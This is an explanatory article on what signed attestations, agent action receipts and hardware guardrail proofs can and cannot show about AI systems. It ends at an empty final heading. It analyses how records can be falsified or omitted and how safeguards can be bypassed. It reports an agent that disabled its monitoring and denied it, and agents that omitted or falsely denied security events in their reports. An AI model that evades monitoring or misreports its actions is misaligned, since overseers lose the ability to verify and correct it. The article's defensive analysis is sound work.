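# What self-issued attestations can and cannot prove about AI system behavior

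## The roles in remote attestation, and how far a signed claim should shift belief

In a self-issued attestation, the party responsible for a system makes a claim about it, and that party or people under its control also appraise the claim. Companies that run AI systems issue such claims as signed records of what an agent did, cryptographic proofs that a safety filter ran, or declarations that a product meets a legal requirement. People outside the company can rarely inspect the system, so they have to decide how much to believe the claims.

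In computer security, remote attestation is a procedure in which one computer sends another evidence about its own state, such as which software it started with, so that the other can decide whether to deal with it. A bank's server, for instance, might refuse a transaction from a machine whose state it cannot establish. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes the roles in such an exchange and the messages that pass between them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document that defines terms but does not prescribe a particular protocol.

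The RFC distinguishes trust, a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. Attestation provides information about trustworthiness, but the party that bears the consequences still decides whether to trust the system.

### One message, from device to server

In one example from the RFC, a manufacturer wants to keep the machine-learning model that runs on its devices secret, even from the customers who own the devices. Each device can store the model encrypted, and a server releases the decryption key only to devices in an acceptable state. The device is the Attester, which produces Evidence about itself. The Verifier appraises the Evidence and issues an Attestation Result. The server is the Relying Party, which uses the Attestation Result to make a decision, in this case whether to release the key.

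Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, break exchanges of this kind into steps. Applied to the device and the server, they run as follows:

1. The server sends the device a request that contains a nonce, a random number that nobody could have guessed in advance.
2. The device collects Claims about itself. Many of these are Measurements, that is, cryptographic hashes of the code or configuration it loaded.
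3. The device signs the Claims and the nonce together, with a key that only its measuring component can use. The signed bundle is the Evidence.
4. The server forwards the Evidence to the Verifier without interpreting it.
5. The Verifier checks the signature, the device's identity and the nonce. It then compares the Claims with Reference Values, the known-good values for that type of device, which typically come from the manufacturer.
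6. The Verifier returns a signed Attestation Result to the server.
7. The server applies its own policy to the result and releases the key or withholds it.

The RFC calls this sequence the background-check model, after the employer who contacts an applicant's former employers. The alternative is the passport model, in which the device first sends its Evidence to the Verifier, keeps the Attestation Result it receives, and presents it to any Relying Party that requests it, as a traveler presents a passport.

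The Relying Party can reject a device that passes the Verifier's appraisal. A company may find that every laptop from a given manufacturer is healthy and still admit only the laptops it owns. Birkholz and colleagues write, "By default, the Relying Party does not believe the Attester to be compliant." The server therefore withholds the key if it receives no Attestation Result or receives one it cannot authenticate.

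### Measurement from outside the part in question

A device that simply reported on itself would be a poor source, since malware could send the same report as a healthy device. The RFC therefore divides the Attester into a Target Environment, which is examined, and an Attesting Environment, which reads the Target Environment's code, memory and settings, turns them into Claims and signs them. Collection must be reliable enough that, in the RFC's words, "a Target Environment cannot lie to the Attesting Environment" about its trustworthiness. The signing key must also be inaccessible to the Target Environment and, in many cases, to the device's owner.

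Real machines start in stages, and each stage measures the next. The RFC's example has a BIOS in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The BIOS hashes the bootloader before running it, and signs the hash or stores it where the bootloader cannot change it. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel. A Verifier therefore receives one set of Claims about the bootloader, signed by the BIOS, and another about the kernel, signed by the bootloader. It has to check them in that order, because a corrupted bootloader could report a clean hash for a corrupted kernel. An earlier stage makes the Claims about each later one, which is what Birkholz and colleagues mean when they write, "Normally, Claims are not self-asserted."

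Nothing measures the read-only memory at the bottom layer, so the Verifier depends on an Endorser, typically the manufacturer, to vouch that the device can measure and sign correctly. The RFC calls components that rest on an Endorsement alone "roots of trust".

A genuine chip can still sign a false value. The Trusted Platform Module, a common security chip, does not actively collect Claims, so another component has to supply them. The Attesting Environment then includes both the chip and that component, and the Evidence is reliable only if the component supplies accurate values.

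To recognize genuine keys, the Verifier also keeps a store of trust anchors, which are public keys it accepts in advance, along with data that limit what each key's holder may vouch for. This store usually includes the manufacturer's key, and the Relying Party has its own store that includes the Verifier's key. Anyone who can write to these stores can make any device pass attestation.

The nonce prevents a device from passing off old Evidence as new. Without it, a device could save Evidence from when it was healthy and replay it after an attacker had taken over. If someone other than the device chose the nonce, a signature that covers it must have been made after the request. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, points out that an Attester that picks its own nonce can prepare Evidence in advance and present it when it no longer describes the machine.

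Even a proper nonce dates the signature and leaves the age of the Measurement open. A device may hash its software at startup and sign the hash weeks later. In the RFC's nonce-based scheme, a Verifier that wants to limit the age of the value itself checks that

(t_appraised − t_nonce sent) + (t_signed − t_measured) < threshold

and only the Attester can supply the interval between measuring and signing. Timestamps would be simpler, but they need a clock that the Verifier can trust. Many trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas that run code and can sign a statement of which code they loaded, have no clock inside them.

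Sardar's paper, an individual draft that criticizes several IETF documents on attestation and that the IETF has not endorsed, is useful for identifying the adversary. Ordinary network security assumes two honest machines and an attacker on the network between them. In remote attestation, the attacker may have administrator rights on the machine that produces the Evidence, or physical possession of it. A company that attests to its own AI service has both, so how far its signed claims can be trusted depends heavily on whether it can access the signing key.

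### Which roles one party can hold

Birkholz and colleagues let one entity take several roles, in combinations they describe as "arbitrary". What a reader learns depends heavily on which roles are combined.

In the example of the secret model, the manufacturer can run the Verifier on the same server that releases the key, and the RFC lists this as a variation of the background-check model. Combining the roles does not weaken the appraisal, because the manufacturer would be harmed by a wrong verdict and so has every reason to be strict. It also no longer depends on anyone else's appraisal. It does need competence and sound Reference Values, but so would a separate Verifier.

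The RFC also describes a case in which an Attester contains a Verifier. A large router has a chassis with several slots, each of which produces its own Evidence, and only the main slot can communicate with the outside. The main slot may appraise the other slots and pass on Attestation Results about them, but a Verifier outside the router still receives Evidence from the main slot. In their 2026 draft, Birkholz and colleagues call an exchange within one entity "local" and note that the functions are typically in environments isolated from each other. The RFC leaves it to implementers to establish that a design is still secure "despite the lack of separation".

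Without the outside Verifier and the isolation, the check disappears, because the party that produces the Evidence also writes the appraisal policy and picks the Reference Values. According to the RFC, an attacker who can modify those inputs has compromised the integrity of the process. A company that appraises itself can modify them from the start. It may well use that power honestly, but a dishonest company can issue the same Attestation Result, and outsiders see only the result.

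The value of an Endorsement also depends on who receives it. The RFC suggests that an organization might run its own Endorser, which would vouch only for machines the organization owns, because people with physical possession of a machine can attack it in ways that others cannot. This is a sensible precaution for controlling admission to the organization's own network, but the same Endorsement gives a customer nothing beyond the organization's word.

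### Six statements that an attestation might support

Inferring "the system behaves well" from "the signature is genuine" involves at least six separate statements. Each needs its own support, but they are easy to overlook.

| Statement | What would support it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed it | A signature that matches a known public key | A thief, or the owner, used the key outside the device |
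| It is unaltered | A signature that covers the whole claim | The claim was false from the start |
| The machine loaded this code | A Measurement by a lower layer, and an Endorsement of the bottom layer | The code sat idle, or changed in memory later |
| This code handled this input | A signature over the input and the output, with a key that only the measured code can use | Other inputs took a different route |
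| Nothing is missing | A sequence or count that an outsider can compare with independent records | The complete record shows bad conduct |
| The behavior met the standard | A stated standard, and observation or tests of the behavior against it | The tests missed something, or the standard is poor |

Remote attestation was built mainly for the first three. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) lists machine parts that Evidence can measure, including firmware, the operating system, application code and the configuration of security features. *Flexible Mechanisms for Remote Attestation* similarly distinguishes a system with a known identity, a system made of good parts and a system that behaves as expected. It says that establishing expected behavior requires direct observation or trustworthy indirect observation. An AI model's parts reveal especially little about its behavior. A hash of the weights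 can identify one exact model, but it doesn't show how that model will answer a dangerous request.

Evidence that a machine has loaded certain code also does not prove that this code will handle the data sent to it. Sardar describes relay attacks, in which a dishonest machine passes an attestation request on to a genuine one and presents the genuine machine's Evidence as its own. The signature is valid and the Evidence is unaltered, but the code it describes is running on a different machine from the one that will receive the data. Formal analysis of production systems found a vulnerability of this type with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar proposes binding the Evidence to the particular connection that carries the data.

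Coker, Guttman and colleagues (2011), in *Principles of remote attestation*, had earlier proposed five principles for systems of this kind:

- Evidence should be fresh.
- Comprehensive information about the target should be accessible.
- The target, or its owner, should be able to limit what it discloses.
- Claims should have explicit semantics, so that a reader can derive a decision from several of them.
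- The underlying mechanism should itself be trustworthy.

Explicit semantics is the easiest principle to neglect in a self-issued attestation. A signed message that reads "safety check passed" could refer to almost any row of the table, and a reader who cannot tell which row can infer little from it.

The goals of providing comprehensive information and limiting disclosure conflict. Owners have good reasons to limit disclosure, since Evidence can reveal personal data or weaknesses that an attacker could use. But the same freedom lets an owner leave out anything unflattering. Under the 2026 draft, an Attester may decide whether to provide all the Claims that a Verifier requests. A Relying Party can respond by defaulting to disbelief and refusing to proceed when a requested Claim is absent. This works only for Claims that the Verifier knows to request. If an AI agent takes an action that nothing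 logs, the Verifier has no missing Claim to notice.

### How far belief should move

Suppose, then, that a reader knows which statement a claim is supposed to support. How much more confident should the claim make them? Bayes' theorem gives the answer, and its odds form is the easiest to use. For two hypotheses, that a firm complies with some rule (C) and that it does not (not-C), and a signed claim of compliance (S):

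P(C given S) / P(not-C given S) = [P(S given C) / P(S given not-C)] × [P(C) / P(not-C)]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) states that posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Here, the likelihood ratio is the probability that the claim would be made if it were true, divided by the probability that it would be made if it were false. In this form of the theorem, evidence affects the posterior odds only through that ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) argue that the ratio is the best available measure of the value of evidence in court.

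In a hypothetical example, a reader is 70% confident that a firm complies, which is odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. The firm then publishes a signed statement that it complies. If 98% of compliant firms and 90% of non-compliant firms would sign such a statement, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives about 2.54 to 1, which raises the reader's confidence from 70% to about 72%.

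If the signature instead comes from a process that only 5% of non-compliant firms can get through, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6. The odds become about 45.7 to 1, and confidence rises to about 98%, even if the statement is worded identically in both cases.

| Non-compliant firms that can get the signature | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 70% | Belief, starting from 10% |
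|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.09 | 72% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.96 | 82% | 18% |
| 20% | 4.9 | 92% | 35% |
| 5% | 19.6 | 98% | 69% |

Almost all of the change in the ratio comes from how often non-compliant firms sign. Compliant firms already sign 98% of the time, and raising that to 100% would hardly change the ratio. Better cryptography therefore helps only by making the signature harder for non-compliant firms to get. If any firm is free to sign the statement, a stronger signature algorithm leaves the ratio at 1.09.

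The right-hand column is there to prevent a common mistake, which is to conclude that a firm with the signature is 95% likely to comply because only 5% of non-compliant firms can get it. In court, this error is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant whose blood matches a trace at the crime scene, where an unrelated person would match 5% of the time. If the prior probability that the defendant left the trace is 1%, the match raises it to roughly 17%. The same caution applies to a signature from a firm in an industry where most firms cheat.

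A missing signature can be more informative than a signature. In the weak version of the example, 2% of compliant firms and 10% of non-compliant firms decline to sign. The likelihood ratio for declining is 0.2, so confidence that a firm is compliant falls from 70% to about 32% if it declines. Only about 4% of all firms would decline, and a signature from any of the others raises confidence by two points.

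Nobody has exact figures for how often violators obtain a given signature, but rough bounds can be enough. If a reader is sure only that between 50% and 90% of violators obtain it, the signed claim cannot take them from 70% confidence to near certainty. Such bounds might come from the record of self-certification in older industries.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the statement being tested. A valid signature has a very large ratio for "this key signed it", because forging one without the key is close to impossible. The same signature may have a ratio barely above 1 for "the behavior met the standard", if firms whose systems misbehave sign almost as readily as firms whose systems comply.

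### Outside verification also ends in trust

An obvious objection to preferring outside Verifiers is that they have to be trusted too, so there is no reason to give less weight to the word of the company that built the system. As the RFC acknowledges, the Relying Party trusts the Verifier, and the Verifier trusts the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to protect the keys it installs in its devices, in part with other keys that somebody securely installed earlier. Birkholz and colleagues call this problem recursive. The recursion ends with physical protection, which in some factories means locked doors and limited access. A Relying Party can require the Verifier to attest to its own state first, but somebody then has to appraise that Evidence.

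Taken alone, it may not. A careful company can be a better source about its own system than a careless auditor. The case for the outsider is that it is a second witness, and a second witness adds weight to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. When two witnesses both report compliance, the combined likelihood ratio is

[P(S₁ given C) / P(S₁ given not-C)] × [P(S₂ given C and S₁) / P(S₂ given not-C and S₁)]

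The value of a second witness depends on how often it would approve a non-compliant firm that the first witness has already approved. Suppose the first check is the strong one from the example, with a ratio of 19.6, which leaves the reader with about 2.1% doubt. If a second check of the same quality errs independently, its ratio is also 19.6, and doubt falls to about 0.1%. If half of the non-compliant firms that pass the first check also pass the second, the second ratio is only 1.96, and doubt falls to about 1.1%. A second check that copies the first has a ratio of 1, so doubt stays at about 2.1%.

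Courts have gone wrong by treating related events as independent. English prosecutors charged Sally Clark with murdering her two infant sons. A pediatrician testified that the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and squared that figure to get 1 in 73 million for two. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that genetic or environmental factors may predispose a family to such deaths, so a second death can be far more likely after a first than the squared figure implies. Counting an internal review, a consultant's letter and a signed log as three separate confirmations is the same mistake if all of them draw on one database.

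Adding Verifiers can make attestation less reliable. Sardar objects to a proposal for attestation with multiple Verifiers because one broken Verifier breaks the whole system, and each additional Verifier is one more thing a Relying Party has to trust. The objection is right for designs in which a single Verifier's error can cause a wrong acceptance. Suppose two independent checks each pass 98% of compliant firms and 5% of non-compliant ones. If approval from either is enough, nearly 10% of non-compliant firms pass, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 10, from about 20 for a single check. If the Relying Party requires both approvals, 0.25% pass and the ratio is about 384. The gain from a second Verifier therefore depends on having both check the same statement and requiring both to approve it. However, about 4% of compliant firms then fail, and a second party sees data that may be sensitive.

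Independence is also a matter of degree, and formal separation between organizations is a poor measure of it. An outside auditor who reads only the logs that the company selected will miss whatever the company left out, so the auditor's report adds almost nothing to the company's own claim that the logs are complete. A chip maker that endorses the company's servers has its own engineers and can fail in different ways from the company, so its Endorsement can add a good deal of weight to the claim that a server loaded certain code. But the chip maker has not observed what the model did with its inputs, so its Endorsement provides no evidence about that.

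## Signed receipts for the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by changing files, sending messages or making payments. When somebody disputes an action, the record usually comes from the company that operated the agent, which can edit its own logs. In 2026, several developers proposed that operators sign a receipt for each action or decision, so that outsiders can check whether anyone has altered the record after signing.

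The developers published their proposals as individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months. The IETF has not adopted them as standards, and it asks readers to cite such drafts only as "work in progress".

### One receipt, from request to verification

Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, defines a small receipt for a single decision: whether a request may go on to a language model. The system that makes this decision and signs the receipt is the issuer. The draft includes a sample receipt for a request to the model GPT-4o, dated April 2026, with the policy "budget_guard" and the outcome "ALLOWED". An issuer would produce such a receipt, and a reader would check it, in five steps:

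1. **Hash the request.** The issuer takes the request as the caller sent it, before any redaction, and computes its SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters. Anyone who has the original request can recompute the hash. Anyone who doesn't have it learns nothing from the hash, unless the request is simple enough to guess.
2. **Fill in the fields.** There are twelve required fields, including the customer organization, the model, the policies applied, the time, the issuer's public key and the outcome. The main outcomes are "ALLOWED", "BLOCKED" and "SUPPRESSED", which means that the issuer stopped a runaway loop.
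3. **Canonicalize.** Two programs can write the same data with the fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and a signature over one version would not match the other. The issuer therefore sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces and writes numbers in one fixed way, so that 1.0 becomes 1. The request goes through the same process before the issuer hashes it.
4. **Sign.** The issuer signs the resulting bytes with Ed25519, a common signature algorithm, and adds the signature to the receipt.
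5. **Verify.** A reader checks that the fields are complete and that the public key in the receipt matches the one they already trust for this issuer. They then rebuild the canonical bytes without the signature field and check the signature against them. None of this requires contact with the issuer.

The reader has to get the trusted key from somewhere other than the receipt. Otherwise a forger could invent a receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key. In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) considers such a signature worse than none because it provides "false assurance". Farley added a rule against it after a public stress test exposed the gap in an earlier version of the draft.

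The reader of a receipt checks much less than a Verifier does in remote attestation. The reader has no Reference Values and no Measurement of the software that made the decision, and so has nothing to compare the decision with.

### What a valid receipt proves

According to Chueayen, a valid receipt proves that the holder of the private key attested to the fields in it. This shows that a particular key signed the claim and that the claim is unaltered, which are the first two of the six statements that separate a genuine signature from good behavior.

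The issuer chooses a receipt's timestamp, so an operator that discovers on Friday that it has no record of Monday's decision can write a receipt dated Monday with a valid signature. A thief who obtains the signing key in 2028 can likewise sign receipts dated 2026, and this format gives readers no way to distinguish them from real ones. If the operator has to submit its receipts to an outside log or timestamp authority, a reader can at least establish that a receipt existed by a certain time.

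The model's name in a receipt is just text that the issuer enters. An operator could charge for an expensive model, run a cheap one and sign a receipt that names the expensive one. To establish which model ran, a reader would need remote attestation of the machine that ran it.

A receipt may also accurately record a bad decision. Chueayen states that a receipt does not show that a decision was correct, safe or lawful, and that no evidence format can establish correctness. One required field holds the issuer's estimate, in euros, of the cost that the decision prevented. The signature covers this field like every other, but Chueayen keeps it only for compatibility with existing software and forbids verifiers to treat it as proof of savings.

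The format has no field for the model's answer. A receipt marked "ALLOWED" therefore records that the issuer let a request through, and settling a dispute about what the model replied or what an agent did next would require other evidence. Some other drafts record actions instead, but have a similar limit. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) lists three further claims that a reader might wrongly infer from a signed record of an action: that a named person approved this exact action beforehand, that the machine carrying it out reported success, and that the physical effect occurred. Any of the three can be false while the others are true.

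### 990 receipts for 1,000 actions

Suppose an operator's agents take 1,000 actions in a month and the operator signs receipts for 990 of them. The other ten might be payments above an agreed limit, or a crash might have erased their records. An auditor checks all 990 receipts and finds them valid.

The auditor cannot use this result to judge whether the receipts cover every action. The receipts would all be valid whether the agents had taken 990 actions or 1,000, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the ten unrecorded actions were the only violations, an auditor who works from the receipts will report a violation rate of 0% when the true rate is 1%.

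An obvious remedy is to link the receipts in a hash chain. In the format that Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, describes, every receipt after the first contains a hash of the one before it:

receipt 501 contains H(receipt 500)
receipt 502 contains H(receipt 501)

Each receipt contains the hash of the one before it. If somebody later deletes receipt 501, the hash in receipt 502 won't match receipt 500, and a verifier can see where the chain breaks. Editing receipt 501 also breaks the chain, because its hash changes and no longer matches the one in receipt 502.

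But suppose an agent took an action after receipt 500 and the operator never recorded it. Receipt 500 was still the latest on file when the operator wrote receipt 501, so receipt 501 correctly contains the hash of receipt 500. Numbering the receipts doesn't help either, because the numbers count receipts and not actions, so the 990 receipts still run from 1 to 990 without a gap.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that signed entries and any outside checkpoint of them still verify when an action is left out, because the omission changes neither. The paper also cites an experiment on a hash chain that an agent's software kept about itself. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications, and the chain detected none of them.

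Even against deletion, the chain has two weaknesses. Someone can remove the last ten receipts, and the other 980 will still form a perfect chain. An operator who holds the signing key can also delete receipt 501, recompute every later hash and sign the new versions. A chain on its own therefore protects only the middle of the record, and only against people who don't have the key. Catching the operator requires an outside witness who already holds a later hash. *Bounded Loops* (2026) explains that the strength of the guarantee depends on that witness. A copy of the latest hash in the operator's own terminal is weak evidence, while a copy countersigned by a service that the agent's software cannot reach is much stronger.

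Toraman's version of such a copy is a checkpoint, a signed statement of the chain's highest number and latest hash. Toraman requires a verifier without a checkpoint to report that it cannot determine whether receipts are missing from the end of the chain, which is more honest than reporting that none are missing. An operator might also keep two chains and show them to different readers. Registering the receipts in a transparency log can help expose this, but only if somebody monitors the log and checks that its successive states are consistent.

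### An outside record

For omitted decisions, Chueayen's draft points to "reconciliation against a record the issuer does not produce". In the example, the companies whose services the agents called might have kept their own lists, with 1,000 entries in total. An auditor who matches these entries to the receipts would find ten entries with no receipt. If the auditor has the original requests, the request hashes can be used to match each one to its receipt. If the companies supply only a total, the auditor learns that ten receipts are missing but not which ten.

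The auditor doesn't need to check every entry. If ten of the 1,000 entries in the outside record have no receipt, a random sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 97% chance. A clean sample of 100 is therefore about 2.9 times as likely if the operator's record is complete as if it has ten omissions, and a clean sample of 300 is about 36 times as likely. The auditor has to sample from the outside record because an action without a receipt can't appear in a sample of the operator's receipts.

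Reconciliation can cover only the actions in the outside record. If 700 of the 1,000 actions were calls to other companies and 300 were changes to files on the operator's own machines, the other companies' lists can't be used to check the 300 file changes.

Some designs try to make omission harder inside the operator's own systems. *HANSARD* (2026) describes recording programs, separate from the agents, at five points that an agent must pass through to act, such as calls to a model or a tool. Each program numbers the events on its channel, so a missing record leaves a gap. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines a system in which the component that approves an agent's actions withholds approval until it has safely stored the record, so a crash cannot leave an approved action unrecorded. Both designs protect well against accidents and misbehaving agents. But an operator can still hide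 an action by routing it around these components, which leaves no record and no gap in the numbering.

### Who holds the signing key

The value of a receipt depends heavily on who can sign it. The signing key might belong to the agent's own process, to a gateway the operator runs between the agent and its tools, or to the service that receives the agent's call.

| Holder of the key | What the signature protects against | Who can still falsify or omit |
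|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Later edits by people without the key | The agent, anyone who takes control of it, and the operator |
| The operator's gateway | False accounts by the agent of calls that pass through the gateway | The operator, and an agent that can avoid the gateway |
| The service that received the call | False accounts by the agent or the operator of that call | The service, and an agent that calls no service |

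Giving the signing key to the agent's process is the weakest arrangement. If hidden instructions in a web page take over an agent, the same software that misbehaves also writes the record, as Figuera points out in *Notarized Agents* (2026). An agent can also misreport without any attacker. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a monitoring program and then denied it. If that agent had held a signing key, it could have put a valid signature on the denial. An agent's record of its own actions is therefore good evidence of what the agent claimed, but checking whether the claim is true requires a source that the agent cannot write to.

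*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where planted code could run in place of a genuine software library. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but the agents mentioned a security issue in only 13 of their final reports. Three of those 13 reports stated that the code had not run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs. Omissions were far more common than false denials, and signing a report does not prevent omissions.

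*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. This percentage doesn't estimate how often agents misreport, because it is a share of those episodes rather than of all sessions.

A gateway solves part of this problem. Farley's reference software is a proxy between the agent and its tools that decides whether each call may go ahead and signs the decision. In one of the draft's examples, the proxy refuses a call to a tool named "delete_database" because the agent's trust level is too low. Sahu likewise expects the component that enforces the rules to sign, not the agent. This arrangement helps an operator that worries about its own agents a good deal, as long as the agents can't reach the key or bypass the gateway.

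Gateway receipts do much less to reassure an outsider who worries about the operator. The operator runs the gateway, writes its policy and holds its key, so a gateway receipt is still a self-issued attestation.

### Sello, in which the called service signs

Figuera proposes to move the key out of the operator's hands altogether. In Sello, the protocol that *Notarized Agents* describes, each service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the call. The receipts are for the agent's owner, who may have hired another company to operate the agent and may not trust it. The protocol works as follows:

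1. The agent carries an authorization token, a signed credential that it presents to every service. The token contains the owner's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature covers this key, so the agent cannot substitute another one.
2. The service checks the token and performs the requested action or refuses it. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
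3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key and submits it to a public transparency log.
4. The owner later searches the log for entries that carry a hash of the token. For each one, the owner checks the log's proof of inclusion and the service's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

An operator that controls the agent completely still cannot forge these receipts, because it doesn't have the services' keys. The log also partly protects against backdating. When a service revokes a stolen key, owners reject any receipt signed with that key that entered the log after the revocation. They use the log's timestamp rather than the receipt's, which the thief could have chosen. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

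Signed receipts take little computing time. In Figuera's test on a laptop with a simulated log, the service spent about 0.45 milliseconds on each receipt, and the owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. These figures exclude the time to send a receipt to a real log.

The most basic limit Figuera acknowledges is suppression. An agent that calls no services produces no receipts, so the owner cannot tell whether it did nothing or acted elsewhere. The 300 file changes in the earlier example would leave no trace in Sello. Figuera suggests that certain services could send regular signals whether or not the agent calls them, so that missing signals would be suspicious, but the operator could block those signals too.

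A service can also collude with the operator and sign false receipts, and a single receipt would not reveal this. If an action involved several services, the owner can check whether all of them issued receipts, but this works only if at least one is honest. If an agent calls a database that its own operator runs, the operator is signing the receipt, so the signature adds no independent evidence.

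Completeness is also a problem when searching the log. Sello's inclusion proof establishes that a receipt is in the log, but not that the operator has returned every receipt that matches the search. If twenty receipts match and the operator returns ten, all ten pass every check. To guard against this, an owner can download the whole log and search it, which takes substantial resources, or have services submit each receipt to several independent logs.

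Sello was designed to inform the owner, which limits its use to others. When the owner and the operator are the same company, a regulator cannot read the receipts unless that company decrypts them, and the company could choose to hand over only the harmless ones. The hash of the token is not encrypted, so a regulator who knew the token could count its entries in the log and demand any missing receipts. But the regulator would not learn of actions taken under a token the company had not disclosed. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt to a regulator's key, but has not built this.

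The largest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. They would have to run extra software and protect another signing key, mostly to help someone else's audit. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests this might change if the law required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions with receipts, or if customers paid more for services that issue them.

In the meantime, auditors can use records that services already keep, such as invoices, payment statements and access logs. These usually lack signatures and request hashes, so matching them to an operator's receipts is harder and more error-prone. But the operator did not write them, which matters more than a signature for finding the ten missing actions.

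## Hardware proof that a guardrail ran

An operator's signed receipt can name a safety policy that never ran, because the operator holds the signing key and fills in the name. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem for guardrails, which are programs that screen an AI system's inputs, outputs or tool calls. They consider a developer who offers an agent online and advertises a guardrail, but skips or quietly weakens it. Users cannot inspect the agent, and the developer may have a good reason to keep its instructions secret, since competitors could copy them.

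One solution is to run the private agent behind a public guardrail inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware platform then signs a statement about each response, so the developer's signature is no longer needed.

### One response, from loading to verification

The guardrail is part of a wrapper program with public source code, which handles everything that goes into or comes out of the agent. Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a commercial TEE. The proof for one response takes six steps:

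1. Amazon's platform loads the wrapper into the enclave, the isolated area, and hashes it. The hash is the Measurement, m. Changing a single line of the guardrail changes m.
2. The developer loads the private agent. Because this happens after the Measurement, m reveals nothing about the agent.
3. A user sends an input, x. The wrapper applies the guardrail to the input, to any tool calls and to the agent's output, and produces a response, r.
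4. The wrapper computes a commitment, d = Hash(x, r). Anyone who later substitutes a different question or answer will no longer match d.
5. The platform signs m and d together, with a key that the developer cannot access. A chain of certificates links this key to Amazon's public root certificate.
6. The user follows the certificate chain to the root, compares m with the value they computed from the public source code, and hashes their own copies of x and r to compare the result with d.

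The last step takes about five milliseconds, and the user doesn't need to contact the developer. If all three comparisons succeed, the user knows that this code handled this input, which a measurement taken at startup cannot establish alone.

| Role or input | Who provides it | What a dishonest developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The enclave, where Amazon's platform measures the wrapper | Decline to provide a proof |
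| Endorser | Amazon, through its root certificate | Nothing, without Amazon's help |
| Reference Values | The user, who computes m from the public code | Choose a weak guardrail, or a wrapper with a hidden flaw |
| Verifier and Relying Party | The user | Persuade users not to check |

The claim is only partly self-issued, because the developer chooses the guardrail and runs the service but does not hold the platform's key or appraise the Evidence. If the enclave and the wrapper are sound, the developer cannot produce a valid proof for a response that bypassed the guardrail.

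The user still has to trust Amazon, which the developer pays for hosting. Amazon has little to gain from lying about one customer's guardrail, so its statement makes the developer's more credible. If Amazon offered its own agent this way, it would be both developer and platform, and its statement would add much less credibility.

The Measurement also covers only what is inside the enclave. In the experiments, the agent's language model (GPT-5.1) and one of the guardrail models (Llama Guard 3) ran on outside servers. A valid proof shows that the wrapper was written to request a verdict from Llama Guard through an outside service, but not which model that service used. Jin and colleagues publish the list of outside services in the wrapper's code and leave users to decide whether to trust them.

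Their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram has another gap. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent answers "No" with a proof attached. In this version the commitment covers the response but not the question, so the hash alone cannot show that the answer came from this conversation.

### Tampering tests, delay and price

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time.

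These tests show that the software performs its checks correctly. They are weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker, because each test altered something that a hash or signature covers. An attack that leaves the wrapper, the statement and the response intact would pass all three checks. For example, the private agent runs inside the enclave but is not part of the Measurement. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent execute commands there, it could bypass the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers be allowed to load at this stage only text prompts that cannot execute.

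The delay is modest for a chatbot. Running inside the enclave added between 25% and 38% to the time for each task:

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response, in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Check by Loki, a fact-checking program | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Response, in the Loki test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

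Producing the signed statement took another tenth of a second. Response times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds in the slowest case, so the percentages are approximate.

The server costs $0.192 per hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 instead of $8 for a full month, because the enclave has to keep the whole software environment in memory and so needs a larger machine. A business could easily afford this, but a hobbyist with a free bot might not bother. The lack of a proof is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty as long as few developers offer one.

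### What a pass reveals about safety

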